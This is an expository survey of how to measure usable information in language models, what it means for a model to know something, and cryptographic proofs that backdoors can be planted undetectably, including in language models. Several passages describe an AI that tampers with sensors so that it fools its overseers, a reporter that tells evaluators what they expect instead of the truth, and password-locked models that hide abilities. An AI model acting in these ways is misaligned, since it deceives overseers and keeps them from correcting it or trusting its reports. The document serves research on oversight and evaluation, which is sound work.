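In Shannon's theory, no calculation on *X* alone can increase its mutual information with *Y* (the data processing inequality), but such a calculation can increase V-information. If a program replaces *r* and *s* with the single bit *r* XOR *s*, the V-information for the linear observer rises from 0 to 1. Decryption also increases V-information for someone who can read ordinary text but not ciphertext.

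In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) say that the data processing inequality still holds, because processing only makes existing information more usable. Xu and colleagues say that computation can create usable information. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality holds for mutual information but fails for V-information.

Each layer of a neural network processes information into a more usable form. Hewitt and colleagues compare the activations of BERT, an early language model, with a code that assigns every sentence a unique whole number. Both identify the sentence, so they have the same mutual information with any property of it, such as its grammar. But a simple predictor can infer such properties much better from the activations. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) gives an example from physics, where running a simulation makes structure accessible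 that is only implicit in the underlying description.

Unlike mutual information, V-information can also depend on which variable is used to predict the other. A computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published an efficient method for ordinary computers to recover them from the product. For an observer who can use only efficient methods, the primes therefore provide far more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes.

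Xu and colleagues tested the difference between present and usable information on computer-generated videos of two moving digits. In one version, the digits moved by fixed rules, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information. They measured how well an image-prediction network could use one frame to predict another. Nearby frames were generally more useful, and they could recover the order of frames less than nine apart.

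### Does a more powerful observer always gain more?

Adding functions to V can never raise *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*) or *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*|*X*). But V-information is the first entropy minus the second, so it falls if the first falls by more than the second.

Suppose the answer is "yes" 95 per cent of the time, and *X* always reveals it. Suppose also that an observer must assign a probability of 80 per cent to one answer and 20 per cent to the other. With *X*, the observer's loss is 0.32 bits. With a blank input, the observer does best by favouring "yes" every time, for an average loss of 0.42 bits. The V-information is the difference, 0.10 bits.

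If the observer also has a predictor that gives "yes" a probability of 95 per cent whatever *X* is, the loss with a blank input falls to 0.29 bits. This is also lower than 0.32, so the observer does best to ignore *X*, and the V-information falls to zero.

This cannot happen if V already contains every constant predictor, because adding functions then cannot lower *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*). *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) states a similar condition: a task is at least as easy for a larger family if both families can match the overall answer frequencies. Anyone using V-information to compare a weak extractor with a strong one should check this condition or compare the conditional entropies directly.

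### Applying V-information to language models

For a language model, *X* can be whatever the extractor can see. With black-box access that is the output, and with white-box access it can be the activations. *Y* is the correct answer, and V is the set of decoders the extractor can use, such as logistic regression, a large neural network, or a program that contains a key.

Results for one family of decoders, V, may not carry over to another. Xu and colleagues examined methods for removing sensitive attributes, such as race or gender, from the data that a program uses to make decisions. These methods train the data's representation until a neural network can no longer recover the attribute. On three standard datasets, the methods worked well against the type of network used in training but failed against other types. If an auditor finds nothing in a model's activations, that result may therefore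 apply only to the family of decoders the auditor used.

Text can also become more informative for machines but not for people. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) studied product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to decide which products an AI agent would select, then fine-tuned a Llama model to predict those decisions from the listings. Listings created after ChatGPT's release contained 0.143 bits more usable information about the decisions than earlier ones, over 40 per cent of the largest possible increase. A study with human readers found little or no change in how much information people could use.

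Ethayarajh and colleagues take *X* to be the question and V to be everything that fine-tuning could turn the model into. On the French test, V-information would measure how much seeing the French word helps the best fine-tuned version predict the English one. This suits the auditor, who can fine-tune. A set of prompts for an unchanged model is harder to treat this way, because the model may be unable to ignore part of its input, which would violate the optional ignorance condition. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) adapts the approach to prompting.

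#### What the model adds to what the extractor has

Activations often contain much of the question that produced them. An extractor who knows French could recover the word *pamplemousse* from the French model's activations and translate it themselves. High V-information would then be weak evidence that the model knows French.

Conditional V-information deals with this by subtracting what the extractor could predict from some baseline *B*, such as the question:

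*I*<sub>V</sub>(*X*→*Y*|*B*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*|*B*) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*|*B*, *X*)

Hewitt and colleagues estimate it by training two predictors, called probes. Both receive the baseline, but one also receives the activations, while the other receives a row of zeros in their place. The estimate is the difference between the two probes' losses.

Conditioning can also reveal information that seemed to be missing. In the XOR example, *s* alone gives neither observer any usable information. An observer who already has *r* and can use the product term gains 1 bit from *s*, while the linear observer still gains nothing.

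Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo, an early language model with two layers that process words in context. They measured how well probes could predict each word's part of speech. A simpler method, which subtracts the score that a probe gets from the words alone, gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional V-information gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss in the second layer concerned information that was already available from the words themselves. (Whether such a probe shows that a model *knows* grammar is a separate question.)

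#### Scoring single questions

V-information is an average, and an average can hide large differences between questions. Ethayarajh and colleagues define pointwise V-information for one question *x* with the correct answer *y*:

PVI(*x*→*y*) = log<sub>2</sub> *g*′[*x*](*y*) − log<sub>2</sub> *g*[∅](*y*)

Here *g*′ is the best predictor given the question, and *g* is the best predictor given only a blank. In practice, a researcher fine-tunes one copy of the model with the questions and another without them, then tests both on new examples. If *g* gives the right answer a probability of 1/8 and *g*′ gives it 1/2, the question provides 2 bits of usable information about the answer.

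Unlike the average, a pointwise score can be negative. The researchers fine-tuned BERT to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The sentence "Wash you!", which the dataset labels ungrammatical, scored −4.6 bits, meaning that the copy that saw the sentence gave the right label about 24 times less probability than the copy that did not. Other sentences scored low because the dataset's labels were wrong. Likewise, a low score for a word on the French test might mean that the model cannot translate it or that the answer key is wrong.

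### How many examples an estimate needs

Mutual information is hard to estimate from samples when *X* is a long list of numbers, as activations are. One method that Xu and colleagues discuss cannot give an estimate above the logarithm of the number of examples in a training batch, even when the true value is higher. V-information is easier to estimate because the researcher only has to search V.

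Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error. Suppose the logarithm of every probability that functions in V assign lies between −*B* and *B*. Let *Î* be the V-information that the best functions achieve on a sample of *N* examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|*I*<sub>V</sub> − *Î*<sub>V</sub>| ≤ 4*R*<sub>*N*</sub> + 2*B*√(2 ln(1/δ)/*N*)

The term *R*<sub>*N*</sub>, called the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random noise in *N* examples. It is larger for more flexible families and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*.

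With *B* at 5 bits, 10,000 examples and 98 per cent confidence, the second term alone is about 0.30 bits. A million examples would reduce it to 0.03. The bound allows for the worst case, so actual errors may be much smaller, but it shows why flexible decoders need more data. A very simple family, by contrast, is easy to estimate but may miss the information entirely, as the linear observer did.

Ethayarajh and colleagues partly avoid the problem by training on one set of examples and measuring on another, but they still found that too much training spoiled the estimate. After ten passes through a large dataset of sentence pairs, V-information was at its lowest for all four models, although accuracy had declined only slightly. The probability the models assigned to correct answers had started to fall well before their accuracy did.

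### Separating structure from apparent randomness

V-information requires the researcher to choose a target *Y*, and it treats every predictor in V as free, however long its description. Finzi and colleagues introduce a measure called epiplexity that needs no target and counts the description. Among all the probability models that a computer can run within a time limit *T*, they pick the program *P*\* that makes this total as small as possible:

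|*P*| + E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/*P*(*X*)]

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. Epiplexity is the length of *P*\*, and it measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can find. Time-bounded entropy is the second term for *P*\*, and it measures the part of the data that still looks random to that observer.

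A million coin tosses have very low epiplexity, because the best available program is a short one that assigns every string equal probability. Their time-bounded entropy is a million bits. The output of a pseudorandom generator looks much the same to an efficient observer without the seed. A string that repeats 01 has little epiplexity and little time-bounded entropy.

Finzi and colleagues measured entropy and epiplexity in cellular automata, in which a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step according to a simple rule. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted the result almost perfectly, so both measures were low. Under rule 30, the models made no progress, so entropy was high and there was almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54, the models kept improving as training continued, and epiplexity was high and entropy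 moderate. The rules are about equally simple to write down, but the amount an observer can learn from their results differs greatly.

The split between structure and randomness depends on the observer's time limit. With more computing power, an observer can usually find more structure, and less of the data looks random. The order of the data can matter too. In models trained on chess games, placing the final board before the moves, rather than after them, increased both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy. Predicting the moves from the board is harder, but the models learned more structure in doing it.

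Epiplexity alone does not indicate whether the structure in some data is useful for French, chess or anything else, and Finzi and colleagues do not claim that it does. To apply it to a particular task, a researcher would use its conditional version, which measures the length of the program needed to predict *Y* from *X*. In the keyed example, the answers are almost pure entropy to an efficient observer without the key, but a short program can predict them all if the key is an extra input.

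Measuring epiplexity exactly would mean searching through all possible programs, so the researchers use neural networks instead. Their simpler method records a model's loss during training and adds up how far it was above its final level, which is convenient but not rigorous. Their more careful method trains a student model on text from a teacher model and adds up the differences between the two models' predictions, but it is typically two to ten times slower. The simpler method usually gives estimates several times larger, although the two methods mostly rank datasets in a similar order. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), both methods take too much compute to guide training from one batch of data to the next.

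### Measuring usefulness for decisions

An auditor may care more about how many answers an extractor gets right than about the probabilities behind them. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that probabilities are also hard to compare between language models, partly because models differ in style. Their generalised V-information replaces the loss with a utility function *u*(*y*, *c*), the value of giving the response *c* when the truth is *y*. The best average utility with *X* is

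*U*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*|*X*) = sup<sub>*d* in V</sub> E[*u*(*Y*, *d*[*X*])]

where sup is the highest value that the decoders *d* in V can reach or approach. Generalised V-information is *U*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*|*X*) minus the best average utility with a blank input. If the responses are probabilities and the utility is the logarithm of the probability given to the truth, this is ordinary V-information. With accuracy as the utility, the result is in percentage points instead of bits.

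Whether information counts as usable can depend on how predictions are scored. In the first XOR example, logistic regression gained 0 bits. But a linear rule that answers yes when *r* + *s* is at least 1, and no otherwise, is right in three of the four cases, while guessing is right in two. Measured by accuracy, the linear observer gains 25 percentage points from the same activations.

The rule is always right when both stored bits are 0 and right two times out of three otherwise. Logistic regression cannot express those levels of confidence, so it earns no credit under the logarithmic score. With the product term, the observer gets every answer right and gains 50 points. A claim that an extractor cannot use some information must therefore specify both a scoring rule and a family of decoders.

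Generalised V-information keeps the basic properties of V-information. If the decoders satisfy optional ignorance, it is never negative, and it is zero when *X* and *Y* are independent. Adding decoders to the family never lowers the best utility, with or without *X*, so the caution about comparing differences still applies.

### What these measures leave out

All of these definitions use the best predictor or decoder in V, but it may be impossible to find. Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that training a large language model isn't guaranteed to find the best one. The estimate will be too low if training misses the best predictor that uses *X*, and too high if it misses the best predictor for a blank input. An estimate can also be slightly above or below zero when the true value is zero, so Zhang and colleagues treat anything under 0.01 bits as zero.

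Hewitt and colleagues note that V-information also leaves out how much data someone needs to find a good predictor. Two auditors might use the same kind of neural network, one with fifty French–English word pairs and the other with a million. They have the same V, but perhaps only the second could train a predictor that works. To compare them fairly, a researcher has to fix the training data as part of the extractor's resources.

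Finally, these measures suit a single prediction or response better than a long task. A model that writes and repairs software may take hundreds of steps. If it has a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. Its actions also change what it sees next, so an early mistake can lead to error messages and broken files that never appeared in the examples used to estimate V-information. The estimate doesn't measure how well the model would recover from them.

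## When does a model know something?

Cryptographers defined what it means for a machine to know something decades before anyone asked the question about language models. A person can log in to a computer by proving that they know a secret without revealing it. The designer of such a system needs a definition of "know" that applies to any program that might try to log in. Under the usual definition, a machine knows a secret if an efficient procedure, called a knowledge extractor, can compute the secret when given access to the machine.

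### Proofs of knowledge

In a proof of knowledge, a prover tries to convince a verifier that it knows a secret matching some public information *x*. *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) gives a precise definition. Let *p* be the probability that a given prover convinces the verifier. Let κ, the knowledge error, be roughly the probability that a prover could convince the verifier without knowing the secret. The verifier's test must meet two conditions whenever a matching secret exists.

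1. Some prover convinces the verifier every time.
2. A single extractor works on every prover. If *p* is greater than κ, it finds a matching secret in an expected number of steps no greater than |*x*|<sup>*c*</sup>/(*p* − κ), where |*x*| is the length of the public information and *c* is a constant.

The extractor may send the prover any message, and each reply counts as one step. The extractor cannot see the prover's private notes or random choices, because Bellare and Goldreich wanted to capture only the knowledge that the interaction demonstrates.

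The formula allows the extractor more steps when the prover succeeds less often. Suppose κ is 0.5. For a prover that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the formula divides by 0.4. For one that succeeds 50.1 per cent of the time, it divides by 0.001, so the extractor may take 400 times as many steps. Commonly cited earlier definitions required nothing of the extractor when a prover succeeded too rarely, which made them unreliable as parts of larger systems.

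In one test, two networks of dots and lines are identical except for how the dots are numbered, and the prover claims to know how the numberings correspond. The prover sends a third, shuffled copy. The verifier then picks one of the two original networks at random and asks how the copy matches it. A prover who doesn't know this correspondence can prepare for only one of the two networks, so it passes half the time, which gives the test a knowledge error of 0.5. Twenty rounds in a row reduce the knowledge error to about one in a million.

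### Schnorr's protocol with small numbers

Schnorr's protocol shows how an extractor works. A small example uses the remainders left when powers of 2 are divided by 23. These remainders repeat every eleven powers, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11, meaning that each is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 11. The prover's secret is the exponent *x* = 7. The public number *h* is 13, the remainder when 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 is divided by 23. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody has a practical way to compute *x* from *h*.

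1. The prover picks a random number *r* = 4 and sends *u* = 2<sup>4</sup> = 16.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge *c*.
3. The prover replies with *z* = *r* + *cx*, modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that 2<sup>*z*</sup> equals *u* × *h*<sup>*c*</sup>, modulo 23.

If the challenge is 3, the prover computes 4 + 21 = 25 and replies 3. Both sides of the check are then 8. If the challenge is 5, it computes 4 + 35 = 39 and replies 6, and both sides are 18.

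The extractor gets both replies. It runs the prover until the prover has sent 16, gives it the challenge 3 and records the reply. Then it rewinds the prover to the moment after it sent 16 and gives it the challenge 5. Because *r* is the same both times, subtracting one reply from the other removes it:

*x* = (3 − 6)/(3 − 5) = 3/2 = 7 (modulo 11)

The last step holds because 2 × 7 = 14, which leaves 3.

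An ordinary verifier can't rewind the prover, as lecture notes from UT Austin point out, so it sees one reply for each *r*. It could have made up that record by itself, by picking the challenge 3 and the reply 3 and then working out that *u* must be 16 for the check to succeed. The verifier therefore learns nothing about the secret that it couldn't already work out from *h*. Lecture notes from Stanford make this claim for an honest verifier, one that picks its challenges at random as the protocol requires.

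A prover without the secret can cheat in the same way by guessing the challenge in advance, which works one time in eleven. To succeed more often, it would need to be able to answer two different challenges for the same *u* at least some of the time, and an extractor could then compute the secret from the two answers.

*Classical proofs of quantum knowledge* (Vidick and Zhang, 2020) includes the power to rewind in the standard definition of knowing a secret. Someone who holds a language model's weights can also rewind, by saving the model's state partway through a conversation and trying a thousand different continuations from there. Customers talking to a customer-service model can't do this if they each get only one conversation.

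Two features of the cryptographic case make it easier than most questions about language models. The extractor can check its answer by computing whether 2<sup>7</sup> leaves a remainder of 13. With realistic numbers, the extractor also could not have found the secret without the prover. In the small example, it could ignore the prover and try all eleven exponents, so its success would not be evidence of what the prover knows.

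### When nobody can check the answer

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it.

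Christiano and colleagues argue that an accurate predictor "knows" about the tampering, because otherwise it could not predict what the camera would show once the footage stopped matching the room. Unlike the cryptographic standard, this informal one credits the predictor with a fact if it uses the fact to predict better, whether or not anyone can extract it.

Christiano calls facts that a model has but that people cannot directly check "inaccessible information". For example, a model that predicts a customer's next email might do better by keeping track of whether she is angry. Its developers can compare the predicted email with the real one and train the model on the difference, but they can't do the same for her anger because they have no record of it.

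Whether information is inaccessible depends on who wants it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) gives the example of Neptune. Astronomers inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but none of them observed it as a planet until Johann Galle used a telescope in 1846. In another example, a drone sends its operator all the readings from its laser scanner. The operator can't interpret them, so the drone may estimate the shapes of nearby objects much more accurately. V-information measures the operator's kind of limit, which is being unable to decode available data, rather than the lack of access that Galle's colleagues faced.

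#### Two reporters that pass the same training

An obvious plan is to add a reporter to the vault's predictor, which would use the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answers, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder cases.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The direct translator puts the contents of the predictor's internal model into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator locates the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

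The translator and the simulator both get every training question right, because people were right about all of those cases. They differ when the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice. The translator then answers that the diamond is gone, and the simulator answers that it is safe. If people make even one mistake in the training answers, the simulator fits those answers better, because it reproduces the mistake.

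#### The impossibility result

Friedl and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect facts about the world, a model's decisions and the reward it gets in training. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the model's picture of the world. A referee who wrongly calls a player offside after trusting a mistaken linesman is honest but not truthful.

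Honest answers and correct answers are the same for a capable enough model with enough information, so rewarding correct answers seems a sensible way to train honesty. But a person or program has to judge which answers are correct. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about this evaluator.

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every model that performs optimally under that training gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones.
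- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a model that gives the evaluator's answers.

Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or faulty, and some faults are too subtle for the engineer to see. If developers train a model on the programs with subtle faults, using the engineer's labels, they reward it for copying the engineer's errors. If they leave those programs out, a model that predicts the engineer's opinion gets the same reward as one that predicts whether a program is correct, and more labels from the same engineer don't solve the problem.

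The second result assumes that the training method doesn't favour any of the models that perform optimally on the training cases over the others. It then concludes that training *may* produce the wrong model, without estimating how likely that is. Real training methods probably favour some solutions, and a method that examined activations could be designed to favour the direct translator. The theorem doesn't rule this out, so its title is stronger than what it proves.

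Other assumptions make the problem easier than it would be in practice. The model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, the model is never wrong about what it observes, and each question is only about the value of one variable. The first result also covers only diagrams with one decision that affects nothing except the reward, and it holds for almost all of them. Friedl and colleagues note that if a model's concepts did not match human ones, it might be hard even to define an honest answer.

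### Does a probe find knowledge or create it?

A reporter is a kind of probe, like the ones that Hewitt and colleagues trained to predict parts of speech from a model's activations. When such a probe succeeds, the model may have worked out each word's part of speech. But the activations may only identify the words, and the probe may have learned from its own training examples that "river" is a noun. The same problem arises with an extractor that could have found the secret without the prover.

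Control tasks measure how much a probe can learn by itself. A researcher gives every word a random label, so that "river" is always 17 and "sing" is always 4, and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The language model cannot have learned them, because the researcher invented them after its training. Any success above chance comes from the probe memorising which label goes with which word.

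Suppose a probe that is a large neural network scores 97 per cent on grammar and 92 per cent on the control task, while a linear probe scores 95 and 70. The linear probe gives better evidence that the model represents grammar, despite its lower grammar score, because its two scores differ by 25 points rather than 5. This difference is called the probe's selectivity. Low selectivity shows only that the probe could have done well without relying much on the model's representation of grammar, so the model may still have one.

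Researchers also limit the complexity of probes directly, for example by allowing only linear probes, providing few training examples, or counting the bits needed to describe the probe and its errors. Each of these limits affects what a probe can find. A linear probe that reads 4,096 activations and chooses among 45 parts of speech has more than 184,000 weights, which leaves plenty of room for memorising. A linear probe can also miss simple patterns, such as the XOR of two stored bits.

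A probe tests what the model knows only if the probe itself is limited, because a powerful enough probe could analyse the grammar of the original sentence without any help from the model. But a weak probe may overlook information that is there, so a claim about what the model knows should include the probe's limits.

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. To test that, researchers can change the activations so that the probe's prediction changes, then check whether the model's output changes to match. Being able to recover a fact from the activations with a probe may be enough to meet the cryptographic standard, but the standard in the vault example requires the predictor to use the fact.

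#### What probes find and what models answer

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a probe can decode from a model's activations and what the same model answers when asked. They labelled requests that someone might send to an AI assistant by whether each needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. They trained linear probes on 1,600 labelled requests, using activations from just before the model began its answer. They also asked each model to label the requests itself, after giving it a description of the labels and four worked examples.

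The test used 920 new requests and four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Depending on the model, the probes got all three labels right for 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of requests, while the model's own answers did so for 54 to 69 per cent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were right and the model's answer was wrong on 29.6 per cent of requests, and the reverse happened on 3.6 per cent.

Some of that gap probably comes from the probes' training. Choo and colleagues also trained three classifiers on the text of the same 1,600 requests, without using any of the four models. These scored 83 to 86 per cent, also much better than the models' own answers. The labels follow conventions that are easier to learn from 1,600 examples than from four. For instance, a request to find a hotel counts as changing nothing, even if the user plans to book a room. Llama's answers about whether a request changes something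 in the world were only 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the probe's.

The activations seem to contain information that the text classifiers missed. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes scored 58 to 62 per cent and the text classifiers scored 36 to 39. One such request asks about a report called "Current Stock", but the request already includes the figure it asks for. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts or further training might get the models to produce the labels. They did not test whether the models use this information when choosing a tool.

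### Five definitions from philosophy

Philosophers usually require more than a correct answer for knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) turns five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions for language models. It counts a model as believing a statement, such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany", if the model gives it high confidence compared with alternatives that name other cities.

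One test of some of the definitions used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs, which contradicts its other answers.

| Definition | What the model needs | Does it know that platypuses are mammals? |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | A true belief, belief in everything that follows from it, and no belief that contradicts it | No, because of its answers about eggs |
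| Justified true belief | A true belief with a justification, such as sound reasoning or a source in the training data | Yes, its step-by-step explanation was correct |
| Knowledge as a basic concept | The statement is in the model's "knowledge bank" | No useful verdict if the bank is whatever the model outputs |
| Intellectual virtue | A true belief that the model reached only because it was aiming at the truth | Not tested |
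| Predictive accuracy | A belief that is probably true, along with its relevant consequences | Yes, since its belief about mammals and eggs is mostly right |

The first definition is very strict. Many people would give the same answers about platypuses and mammals, but few of us would say those people don't know what a platypus is. A statement also has endless consequences, so a tester can check only a sample. The second definition is easier to meet, but a model can write a correct explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached its answer. Testing the fourth would mean finding out what caused the belief, and Fierro and colleagues say that how to do this is an open question.

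They also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. The definition based on intellectual virtue is one of the hardest to test, but 62 per cent of philosophers and 57 per cent of computer scientists agreed with it. Only 11 per cent of philosophers and 34 per cent of computer scientists said that the language models of 2024 knew things, while 24 and 55 per cent said that language models could in theory.

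None of the five definitions specifies who should be asking. The password-locked French model gives high confidence to "grape" or to "grapefruit" depending on whether the prompt contains the secret string, so a tester has to choose a prompt before determining which answer the model believes.

### How well does one stated probability describe a belief?

If a model has a belief, its answers to different questions about the same thing should fit together. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number could explain those answers. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. For each case they asked for 16 responses, including a probability, a rating and decisions.

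Some of the decisions were the same choice in different words. In one version, the model should act if the probability is above 20 per cent. In another, it can take a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1. In a third, missing a real case is four times as bad as a false alarm. A model that maximizes its average result and estimates the probability at 30 per cent should act in all three.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the model's degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1, from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. They required the predicted chance of acting to rise with the degree of belief, because otherwise one number with enough decimal places could encode any behaviour. They scored the predictions by how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where guessing gets 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and those for weaker models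 scored much lower.

For the best models, estimating the belief from the stated probability alone kept over 90 per cent of the predictive performance above chance. For example, if chance is 0.50, all the other responses together score 0.90 and the stated probability scores 0.87, then the stated probability keeps 0.37 out of 0.40, or about 92 per cent. For weak models, the stated probability was a worse summary. These models also often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the choice was worded as a bet.

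The belief may belong more to one run of a model than to its weights. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. An evaluator who asks once could therefore get an answer that predicts that run's behavior well but the next run's less well.

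Consistent answers also don't show that an evaluator has extracted all the information in the model. The human simulator in the vault example could easily pass this test by putting the probability that the diamond is safe at 98 per cent, accepting bets at matching odds and recommending against calling the police, even while the predictor's activations contained the details of the theft.

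## Can a hidden ability be impossible for any efficient examiner to find?

Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often unlocks a password-locked model, so its ability is hidden mainly from people who cannot fine-tune it. Cryptographers have proved that a much stronger kind of hiding is possible for certain kinds of model, where nobody without a key can tell a model with a planted secret from an ordinary one, even by reading all the weights. Most of the proofs assume that some well-studied mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer.

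### When do two models look the same?

Suppose a supplier can make a model in two ways. The honest way is to train it as the customer asked. The other way also plants a secret. An examiner receives one model and has to say which way the supplier made it. Cryptographers call the examiner's procedure a distinguisher. It takes in the model and answers 1 for "planted" or 0 for "honest". Its advantage is

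|Pr[it answers 1 for a planted model] − Pr[it answers 1 for an honest model]|

An examiner who answers "planted" for 53 per cent of planted models and 50 per cent of honest ones has an advantage of 0.03. If planted and honest models are equally likely, this examiner is right 51.5 per cent of the time.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use the standard cryptographic definition of computational indistinguishability, under which two sources of models are indistinguishable if every efficient distinguisher has only a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" both refer to a security parameter *n*, a number that the designer chooses, such as the length of a key in bits. A distinguisher is efficient if it runs in time polynomial in *n*, and it may make random choices.

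An advantage is negligible if, as *n* grows, it eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, 1/*n*<sup>3</sup> and every other fixed power of 1/*n*. For example, 2<sup>−*n*</sup> is negligible. It is much larger than 1/*n*<sup>10</sup> when *n* is 10 (about 10<sup>−3</sup> compared with 10<sup>−10</sup>), but much smaller when *n* is 100 (about 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup> compared with 10<sup>−20</sup>). An advantage of 1/*n*<sup>2</sup> is not negligible, because an examiner who could repeat the test on fresh models from the same source would become reliable after testing a constant multiple of *n*<sup>4</sup> of them.

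The definition describes what happens as *n* grows. To find out whether a particular model is safe from a particular computer, someone still has to work out how large *n* must be.

#### Statistical closeness

Two sources can also be so alike that even unlimited computing power would not help. The total variation distance between sources *P* and *Q* is

½ Σ |*P*(*z*) − *Q*(*z*)|

where the sum runs over every possible outcome *z*. It equals the largest advantage that any distinguisher can have, however long it runs. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time are at a distance of 0.01, so nobody can tell them apart from a single toss with an advantage above 0.01. Two sources are statistically close if this distance is small.

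Pseudorandom generators show how much more an examiner with unlimited time can detect than an efficient one. A generator that stretches 128 random bits into a million can produce at most 2<sup>128</sup> of the 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible strings. An examiner with unlimited time could list every string the generator can produce and check whether a given string is on the list, so the statistical distance between the generator's output and true randomness is almost 1. An efficient examiner has only a negligible advantage over guessing when trying to tell them apart.

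#### What the examiner may see

Both computing power and access limit an examiner. In this literature, "black-box" and "white-box" describe the examiner's access, not the supplier's, because a supplier who plants a secret controls how the model is made.

### Theorems about undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key, and anyone with the key can reverse the model's decision by making small changes to an application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. This mechanism, called a backdoor, is undetectable if efficient examiners cannot distinguish the company's models from honestly trained ones.

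Their first theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Under that assumption, every training procedure has a version with a backdoor that black-box examiners cannot detect. The backdoor is also non-replicable: seeing many altered applications does not help someone who lacks the key make a new one.

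A white-box examiner might well notice this first kind of backdoor. But the theorem's proof shows that even with all the weights, the examiner cannot efficiently find a single input on which the backdoor changes the answer.

Two further theorems give white-box undetectability for simpler models, which have one hidden layer with randomly chosen weights.

- For a method called random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, known as lattices, are hard. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem.
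- For networks that use ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the proof assumes that it is hard to detect a planted clique, which is a group of points in a random network that are all connected to one another.

In both cases the examiner gets the weights and the training data. The random Fourier backdoor is replicable, so anyone who compares one input with its altered version can then alter any other input.

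Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, cover a far wider range of networks by redefining the honest supplier. Their honest supplier trains a network by any method and then obfuscates it, rewriting it so that its workings are hard to understand but its outputs stay the same. A supplier might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. They prove that a supplier can plant a backdoor that is both non-replicable and undetectable to white-box examiners. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, an efficient way of rewriting programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. With a further assumption about hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, they extend the idea to language models. They call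 their constructions purely theoretical.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, study deep networks whose first layer is random, stays fixed during training and compresses *n* input numbers into *m*. Under some conditions on the later layers and the inputs, they prove that the statistical distance between honest and backdoored networks shrinks roughly in proportion to √(*m*/*n*). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a distance of 0.01 requires *n* to be 10,000 times *m*. The distance is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and they show that an efficient examiner can achieve an advantage of about that size in telling the networks apart.

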